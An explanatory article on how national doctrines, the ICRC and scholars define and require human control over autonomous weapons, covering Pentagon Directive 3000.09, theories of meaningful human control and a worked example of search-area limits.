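# Human control over military AI: how national doctrines differ and why

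## What autonomous weapons are and where a human can decide

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Few governments say openly that they would give up human control, but governments disagree about how much a person must decide, what counts as control, whether lawmakers or commanders should set it, and how far it may be loosened to gain speed or to cope with radio jamming or a shortage of soldiers. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that has no fixed definition and varies with the weapon and the situation. China endorsed a ban in 2018, but Wyatt (2020), in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, noted that the Chinese definition leaves out any weapon that an operator can still switch off. Other governments want a treaty that makes human control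 a legal requirement.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Suppose a drone unit wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar. It first has to find a possible target, for example when a receiver picks up a signal from a valley. A person or software then identifies the source as an enemy military radar. The unit may identify five radars but mean to attack only one, so selecting the target is a separate step. Someone with the authority to do so approves the attack. The munition then strikes, often steering itself over the last stretch. Afterwards the unit assesses what it hit, what else it damaged and whether to attack again. Armies name and divide these steps differently, and software can take part in all of them.

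With a human in the loop, the sequence halts before the strike until a person approves that particular attack. Software may already have found the radar, identified it and put it at the top of a list, and may steer the munition after release. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless the operator watching it stops the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, either because the designers provided no way to do so or because the radio link is gone. A person still made an earlier, broader decision to launch the weapon over a certain area, for a certain time, against a certain kind of signal.

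"In the loop" means that a person has a place in the sequence, but not necessarily that they understood the target, had time to doubt the software or could realistically have refused. The term covers both an officer who has watched a site for a day and one who has a few seconds to judge a marked box on a screen. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had a semi-autonomous weapon system, but they made the decision themselves. Wyatt concludes that human control requires verification procedures and thorough training, because supervisors may otherwise act on an overestimate of what the system can do. This is closely related to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

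The arms-control advocate Gubrud (2015) argued that human control is "not meaningful if operators just approve machine decisions and avoid accountability". Gubrud also warned that if a system does everything itself and then waits for a "Go", its makers can easily change it so that it no longer waits. Taking the human out of the loop may therefore require only a small technical change, even where the moral difference looks large. Theories of meaningful human control address what a good decision at the approval step would need. Under this contested standard, people must understand, limit and be answerable for each use of force.

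### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and software that advises

Other governments and campaigners most often start from American definitions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy meets this definition. It is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, and it has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. The Pentagon calls this an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which corresponds roughly to a human on the loop.

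A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has selected. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, also a loitering munition, worked this way. An operator flew the drone, chose the target and gave up control only for the final dive. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone through that dive, could keep following the target even if the data link failed. The Pentagon requires only that a person select the targets, so the weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

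An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a human to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. One example is Israel's Gospel, which recommended buildings and other sites in Gaza for analysts to check. Rules about autonomous weapons mostly do not cover such software, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would place AI agents that plan operations for a commander. This gap is odd because a decision-support system can find and identify targets and propose which to select, leaving the person only the approval, the step most exposed to automation bias.

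The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends almost entirely on the word "select", whose meaning is unclear. The Pentagon's glossary treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group that an operator can select. A model of tank is too general, so a drone sent to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The glossary does not settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one, since the operator did select the formation but it no longer exists.

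Gubrud used the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile to illustrate the same weakness. In its manufacturer's video, the missile reroutes around threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack among several and plans its final approach, all without human contact. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous because a person had picked the target beforehand. Gubrud proposed a simpler test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention, however well it carries out its user's wishes. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the original 2012 directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz objected that this test would include a German torpedo from the Second World War that homed in on propeller noise, which would make the whole debate pointless. Gubrud answered that a treaty could list the old weapons and exempt them. The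 objection still shows a real drawback of the simpler test, which puts a homing torpedo in the same category as a robot that selects its own targets, so people would need another way to distinguish them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words as the Pentagon. So does the Group of Governmental Experts, where states negotiate text on these weapons in Geneva. Its provisional draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human set the parameters of the target. The experts also argued over whether to write "lethal" in front of "autonomous weapon". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks,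 records the objection that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not a feature of it. In September 2025 the chair tried to address this objection by keeping the word but specifying that a weapon could qualify even if it only damaged objects or injured people.

### Autonomy before AI

None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the common mechanism, in which a sensor detects heat, shape, speed, sound or a radio signal, and the weapon attacks if the reading matches a stored target profile. Simple electronics can do that. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended American warships since 1980, can track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself while a sailor supervises. The ICRC considers even a mine a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because its victim sets it off. By that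 definition, governments were already regulating autonomous weapons in 1907, when they restricted automatic contact mines at sea. The Pentagon's directive, however, excludes mines.

Ship-defence guns have caused far less alarm than mines, mainly because of how they are used rather than how sophisticated they are. The crew turns the gun on when it expects an attack. Its targets are fast objects flying at the ship, usually with no civilians nearby, and an operator can stop it. A person on the loop may have only seconds to react, but people made the important judgments earlier, when they chose where, when and against what to use the gun. The ICRC finds that most autonomous weapons in service still operate within similar limits: against missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, often from a fixed position and nearly always under live supervision.

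Designers had already tried to go further with the American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield and look for anything that resembled a tank, a missile launcher or personnel. According to Gubrud, the programme ended in 2005 amid doubts about its reliability, controllability and legality. Armed forces are now trying again with better tools. The ICRC says AI in targeting, swarms and offensive loitering munitions could extend the use of autonomous weapons to more kinds of targets and more crowded places.

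### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other, and states meeting in Geneva reaffirmed this in 2019. Three of its rules govern nearly every question about human control:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and so are soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
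- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

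Each rule calls for a judgment about particular people and things at a particular moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC resolves this by treating the attack as starting when the weapon is activated, which is the last point at which a person can make these judgments. Before activation, a commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would comply with the rules, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That is manageable for a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. It is much harder for a weapon that attacks the kind of utility truck enemy soldiers have been driving, because fleeing civilians drive the same trucks. Attacks on people are harder still, because the law protects a soldier laying down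 a rifle to surrender but not one about to raise it, and a sensor may be unable to tell them apart.

The rule on precautions may also require a commander to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using one is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. In that case, speed alone would not justify using a weapon that doesn't allow intervention. This is the reading of the ICRC, which campaigns for a treaty. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and a government that dates the attack from the strike could require less of the person who switches the weapon on.

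Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, also obliges its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own directive. A reviewer must be able to predict what the weapon will do, which is difficult if its software keeps learning, and the ICRC holds that a change affecting how a weapon selects or attacks targets calls for a new review. Each state reviews its own weapons, and governments disagree about what the existing rules demand of autonomous weapons, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone.

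### Doctrine, practice and diplomacy

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus, so one party can block a decision that all the others support. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the parties from opening treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributed the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

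A country's votes in Geneva and its military manuals are poor evidence of what its army does. It therefore helps to distinguish each country's written doctrine (the directives, manuals and laws that bind its forces), its fielded practice (the weapons those forces have and how they use them), and its diplomatic position (what it proposes, supports and blocks).

In the United States, the layers match only loosely. Its 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons, subject to review, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. In Geneva, its diplomats favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. Less than two weeks after the conference ended, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. Yet Just Security found no report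 that American forces had deployed an offensive weapon with no human control, and no official statement ruling out such a deployment.

People can also keep more control over a weapon than its technology requires. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, with an "operator on the loop". The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. The same aircraft could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what its owner permits, and an outsider cannot tell which by looking at it.

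Practice is harder to document than doctrine or diplomatic positions. Governments publish their doctrine and speak on the record in Geneva, but much of what outsiders know about weapons in use comes from manufacturers, who have a commercial interest, or from the user's enemies. For example, Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone as an autonomous loitering munition.

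## What "meaningful human control" means

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Ministry of Defence officials had been less firm in a doctrine note two years earlier. They described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. They thought this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the law's requirements properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, pointed out the mismatch. It argued that somebody always sets some parameters before a weapon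 starts work, so a promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing.

The group wanted Britain to commit itself to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and named three minimum conditions:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason any object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.
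- **Action.** A person must do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

The phrase "individual attacks" is central here. One attack can include several objects, such as the vehicles in a column. But on this view, control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2016) based this limit on the law of armed conflict, which imposes duties for each attack, so a broader definition of "attack" weakens those duties. If a commander could count a week of autonomous strikes across a province as a single attack, one legal assessment would cover all of them. The operation might then seem acceptable as a whole even if it included strikes that would be illegal if assessed individually.

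Diplomats soon dropped those words. In 2014, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that the phrase was circulating without them and that people meant different things by it. Some had in mind control over the weapon system, others control over its critical functions, and others control over each attack. The phrase is still ambiguous. The title of the ICRC's November 2026 statement, *Autonomous weapons*, calls on states to preserve meaningful human control "over the use of force", which could mean any of these.

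Article 36 said that the phrase "meaningful human control" relied on two premises: that hardly anyone accepts a machine applying force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, isn't in control in any substantive sense. It left governments to negotiate everything between those two cases, and the theories that followed are attempts to define control there.

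### Knowing enough to decide

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) approached the problem by asking how soldiers control the weapons they already have. They borrowed an example of someone who fires weapons without controlling them. A person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb goes on, with no idea what they are firing at or why.

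Compare a fighter pilot who shoots at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also acts entirely on what sensors and computers report, may have only seconds to decide, and hands the missile over to its own guidance after launch. Yet few people would say that the pilot lacks control. The difference, for Horowitz and Scharre, is that the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the missile, the enemy and the wider situation, and judges whether this particular shot is lawful. Neither haste nor dependence on machines rules out control by itself. From cases like these they derived three components:

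1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers build and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that the operators have effective control over its use.

The third component addresses a danger that the other two do not. A weapon might be legal when it works and still do enormous damage when it fails, because a faulty autonomous weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets. In 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews. Horowitz and Scharre cite the case as a real example of an accountability gap, in which a weapon malfunctions and strikes something no human chose, and nobody seems responsible.

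Horowitz and Scharre's standard is fairly permissive. It doesn't require a person to pick each target or to be able to call the weapon back, so an autonomous weapon could satisfy it. It requires operators to have only enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, so they need to know less if their government interprets the law loosely. The standard also leaves two questions open. The first is the level at which control must apply, since a general who writes the rules of engagement and a soldier who fires both exercise some control. The second is whether meaningful human control only helps armies obey existing law or adds a new rule, which could forbid a weapon that complied with every other rule.

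### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the debate about free will for the missing theory. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when the process behind a decision can respond to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person may see every reason to help somebody in the street but be unable to go outside. The process behind that decision isn't responsive enough to reasons for us to blame the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon, its designers and its users as one such process and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

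**Tracking** requires the system to respond, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It must also respond correctly if the facts were different. If a commander wants no attack where children are present, the system must register whether children are there and hold back if they are. A good score on test images is not enough, because software can reach the right answer by using the wrong feature. In one experiment, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have taken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A weapon that recognises armoured vehicles by their engine heat has a similar weakness, since heat is not what makes a vehicle a lawful target.

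**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognize that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Programmers may know a weapon's limits very well but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody acted maliciously and someone knew each relevant fact.

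This account is more demanding than Horowitz and Scharre's in one respect, because it depends on how the machine would behave in situations that may never occur. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept its uncomfortable implication that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime has meaningful control over that weapon. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and responsibility is easy to trace. Meaningful control in this sense shows who is to blame but does not make the attack acceptable, so a treaty would need other rules as well. Applying the tracking condition also requires deciding whose reasons count and which of them are relevant, and governments that disagree about that will disagree about whether a given weapon meets it.

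### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) looked for practical measures that commanders could use to maintain human control over weapons. Their report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It reduces the general requirement for human control to two parts. Users must be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have in the particular place where they use it. They must also exercise judgment and intent in each specific attack, which includes having an effective influence on how the weapon functions.

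They then sorted the means of achieving this into three kinds. Users can limit the weapon itself: the types of target it may strike, the area it may cover, how long it stays active, the size of its warhead, and whether it shuts down or destroys itself when it strays or malfunctions. They can control the surroundings by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warnings on land. They can also supervise the weapon while it operates and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues expected armed forces to need some combination of the three in every foreseeable situation. For instance, users can't supervise a munition that has no radio link, so they have to set tighter limits on its area and flight time.

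Supervision is the most familiar of these measures, but it is easy to overrate. It needs a working link, a display that shows the operator what is around the target, and enough time to act. Operators also struggle to concentrate for long periods and generally do better in an active role than when watching a machine. Boulanin and colleagues adopted a scale of four arrangements from the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and others, in which a human deliberates about every target before any use of force, chooses from a list the system supplies, approves a target the system has selected, or only holds a veto. Like Gubrud, they saw little value in a human who only rubber-stamps the system's calculation, and they warned that such a system could in effect be autonomous.

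In May 2021 the ICRC turned these ideas into a proposal for new law. It recommended that states prohibit two groups of autonomous weapons. One consists of unpredictable weapons, designed or used so that people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The other consists of weapons designed or used to apply force against people. States would regulate all the rest through a combination of four kinds of restriction:

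- limits on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as a warship, as opposed to a farmhouse that soldiers happen to be using;
- limits on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates, so that a person can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack;
- limits on the situation, for example to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
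- requirements for effective human supervision, and for the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The ICRC's wording of March 2026 keeps this structure but tightens it in places. The ban on unpredictable weapons now covers their functioning as well as their effects, and the paper singles out systems whose machine learning lets them change after activation. The absence of civilians, which in 2021 was only an example of a possible restriction, is now the restriction itself. The new text also adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation to the list, for cases where deactivation by a person is not enough.

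The two prohibitions have different justifications. The case against unpredictable weapons is largely legal, since an attacker who can't foresee a weapon's effects can't limit them as the law requires. In 2021, the case against weapons that target people was explicitly ethical as well as legal, and better sensors would not answer it completely. A government could therefore accept the ICRC's reasoning about control and still reject the ban on weapons that target people.

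### A worked example

The restrictions on area and time can make a very large difference, as sensor-fused artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 show. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) explains that the commander positions a search area shortly before launch. After that, the commander has no further control, and the munition strikes the first object in the area that matches its target profile, for example the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor, lorry or school bus might also match that profile.

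A rough estimate of the danger takes one line:

expected mistaken attacks = civilian vehicles met × share of them that the munition misidentifies

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the munition misidentifies 4% of those it encounters as military. If it searches 10 square kilometres, it encounters 5 civilian vehicles on average, and the expected number of mistakes is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. If it searches 1 square kilometre, it encounters 0.5 on average, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.02. Now suppose a loitering munition searches the larger area for an hour and ten more civilian vehicles drive in during that time, so that it encounters 15 in all.

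| Search area | Time searching | Civilian vehicles met | Expected mistakes per munition | Expected mistakes per 100 munitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km² | a single pass | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10 km² | a single pass | 5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 10 km² | one hour | 15 | 0.6 | 60 |

The formula slightly overstates the risk for a munition that can strike only once, because it can't make a second mistaken attack. If the calculation allows for that and assumes the munition finds no real target first, the chance of a mistaken attack is about 18% in the second row and 46% in the third, which leaves the ordering unchanged.

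The first and second rows use the same software, and nobody is watching a screen in either case. The commander has reduced the expected mistakes tenfold just by choosing a smaller area. To get the same result over the larger area, engineers would have to cut the misidentification rate from 4% to 0.4%. The commander exercises control before launch by setting this limit, which is why a weapon with no human in the loop may be under tighter control than one whose operator approves everything.

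The small box, however, works only if the commander knows to within a square kilometre where the target is, and if the target stays there until the munition arrives. This kind of control depends on reconnaissance, which becomes outdated as civilians come and go. The commander's own intentions may also change. Article 36 concluded that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control, but acknowledged that a wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

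The estimate also depends on a 4% rate measured elsewhere. If the munitions all carry the same software and it has trouble recognising a common local lorry, their mistakes will cluster, and 100 munitions may repeat one error many times before anyone notices. This is why Horowitz and Scharre insist on testing.

This arithmetic doesn't settle how many mistakes are too many. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the commander knew enough to judge the launch lawful, and a launch into the smaller box might pass that test. The ICRC's restriction would exclude the launches in all three rows, because it confines these weapons to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present. In 2013, Article 36 asked governments whether it is acceptable to use such a weapon knowing that it will wrongly identify a certain percentage of objects as targets. Armies accept some error in every weapon, including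 human error, but here they would be accepting a rate of error in advance, for targets that nobody has looked at.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the phrase is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to settle the problem but only shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means. Article 36 replied that critics who fixate on the adjective miss the point, because "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments worked out what kind of control they required. In its view, the word was there to show that this work still had to be done.

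That is a good answer to anyone who merely prefers another adjective. The law of armed conflict already contains an open-ended standard, too, since nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes "excessive". But the reply is weaker if governments adopt the phrase as binding law without settling what it requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that even supporters of the requirement disagree about what it demands. The ICRC's restrictions are the better response to this objection because they give an inspector or a military lawyer something to check, such as whether a weapon has a time limit, and the phrase alone does not.

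Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, raises a different objection. She argues that control over an attack is spread among many people and steps, most of which a debate about the last person before the strike leaves out. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot who strikes a fixed target without having identified or selected it, relying on the staff officers, lawyers and commanders who examined it beforehand. Roorda went further and argued that NATO's targeting procedures could keep an autonomous weapon under meaningful control with no operator involved in the attack itself. In Roorda's view, planners who follow the procedures will release the weapon only where it can carry out their intentions, and if they don't follow them, it is clear whom to blame.

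Boulanin and colleagues accept that control is distributed but deny that work at earlier stages can replace control at the point of use. A legal review or a list of approved target types can't account for a bus that turned into the road this morning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that the procedures would be enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to weigh before releasing an autonomous weapon, though an order to weigh these things does not give the general the ability to do it. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that setting, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

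The two sides are closer than they look. The commander who draws the one-kilometre box is also a planner, who acts before the strike and has no part in the munition's final choice of target. The two sides still disagree about how long before the strike the last human judgment may be made, and how specific it must be. Some campaigners would allow almost no gap. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that an operator must decide to initiate each attack close to the time it happens, a requirement that would be hard to meet with many existing weapons.

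One objection to a fixed standard is that it would condemn weapons people have long accepted. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and that there must be a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answered that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They also counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems like the Phalanx. They argued that we can't learn what autonomy changes from a definition that has almost never described real warfare.

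This seems right as a criticism of the word "full", and Horowitz and Scharre themselves preferred Article 36's "adequate". The comparison with the rock is less convincing. Someone who throws a rock can't take it back, but has already chosen what to throw it at. An autonomous weapon selects its target after release, sometimes long after, so the ability to stop it is more useful. Article 36's later version accounts for this by asking for a means of intervention only where a weapon operates over a longer period. Long acceptance of a weapon is also a poor defence by itself. The ICRC points out that states tolerated anti-personnel mines, and tried to manage them with restrictions and precautions, before many states agreed to ban them completely.

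### Control, judgment and involvement

Governments also use words other than "control". Boulanin and colleagues found official texts in which governments called for human judgment, responsibility, intervention, supervision, involvement or authority, each qualified by an adjective such as "appropriate" or "sufficient". They thought that at some level all these terms expressed the same wish to keep a human element in the use of force. The terms do share that aim, but they differ in what they permit.

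A commander might study the intelligence for a day, consult a lawyer, and then release a loitering munition to hunt for vehicles over a wide area for six hours with no radio link. That commander has certainly exercised **judgment**, and perhaps judged well. Judgment happens in a person's mind and can be complete at launch, so the word doesn't require that the commander be able to act on a later change of mind.

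**Control** normally implies being able to affect the outcome. By that standard the commander is in a weaker position, because no one can intervene if a school bus arrives in the fifth hour. Tight limits on area, time and targets could restore control without a radio link, as in the worked example. Article 36 linked control to judgment, arguing that a commander needs control to act on the judgment the law requires. But the person in the room with the light bulb has control without judgment, since they have the power to fire or not, and the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude that case.

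**Involvement** is the weakest requirement. It means that a person takes some part in the process, so it covers both the person with the light bulb and an engineer who programmed the target profile years earlier. A policy that requires involvement must also specify when, by whom and with what power, or it will allow nearly any weapon that somebody switched on.

The adjectives also differ in how far they let the standard vary with context. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it wanted a general principle that would stay the same across contexts. The United States wants a standard that can vary, and according to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that they had deliberately left theirs vague. A flexible standard can account for the varying circumstances of war, but it also lets the government that wants to use the weapon decide what is appropriate.

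The terms countries use don't divide them into clear groups. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, compares the formulas. NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain combines two of the rival terms, promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in Geneva. The article says the formulas share one legal basis but differ in the procedures, training and record-keeping they imply. An Australian officer with ninety seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's software may not know which formula applies.

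## The United States: human judgment without a fixed rule

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order. It binds the armed forces and the department's agencies, but it is not a statute, and the secretary of defense can rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite. The last public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a November 2012 directive.

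The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. Its glossary defines weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and its main provisions set out which officials must approve those weapons. Officials sometimes describe the directive as if it did guarantee human approval of each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

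### What the directive covers

The directive governs the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, both lethal and non-lethal. It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which can include decision-support software.

The directive's central requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This includes commanders' judgment before launch, because the officials who review a weapon check whether its design allows for judgment in planning as well as in use. An officer who chooses the area, time and type of target in advance might therefore supply all the judgment the policy requires. The directive doesn't define a minimum level of judgment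 or require anyone to approve each strike.

Other provisions of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions the person performs and which the machine does, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and the directive lists jamming, decoys and human error among the possible causes of failure.

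The department aims to reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not to eliminate them. The glossary, which sets this goal, notes that the risk would be lowest if the military never attacked anything, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. The directive also doesn't put any kind of target off limits. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but under the American policy a manufacturer could propose one, and the reviewers could approve it.

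### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

If the Army wants a loitering munition that finds and attacks enemy vehicles by itself, three senior officials must approve it before formal development. Two of those officials and a different third official must approve it again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
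| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training make it possible |
| Limits and failures | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target | Staff are monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
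| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Some work can go ahead without senior approval. For most programmes, formal development starts only after engineers have settled a preliminary design, so research and early prototypes do not need the first review. Tests, exercises and experiments do not need the second, because "fielding" means operational use. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them.

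Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some kinds of jamming.

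The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that shoot at objects such as missiles or drones. A supervised gun that fired on people approaching a base would need both reviews, but the directive would not forbid it.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The text doesn't define "urgent" or specify how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the military services must arrange legal reviews under a separate provision, and the general requirement to allow for human judgment still applies. But with a waiver, no senior officials from outside the programme have to check whether the weapon meets that requirement.

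### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the system of two senior reviews both come from the 2012 directive. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the update in 2022, told NOTUS that the drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technologies. They kept the main structure and changed other parts.

The most visible addition is that reviewers must now confirm that a weapon using AI is consistent with the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. One of them, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The Pentagon also created a working group of policy staff, lawyers, testers and military planners to support the reviewers and advise the services on whether a weapon needs review.

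The 2023 text broadened the exemptions. The defensive exemption in the 2012 version covered bases and vehicles with people in them, and the new text added uncrewed vehicles. It also allowed the defending weapon to be located away from the base it protects, connected by a network.

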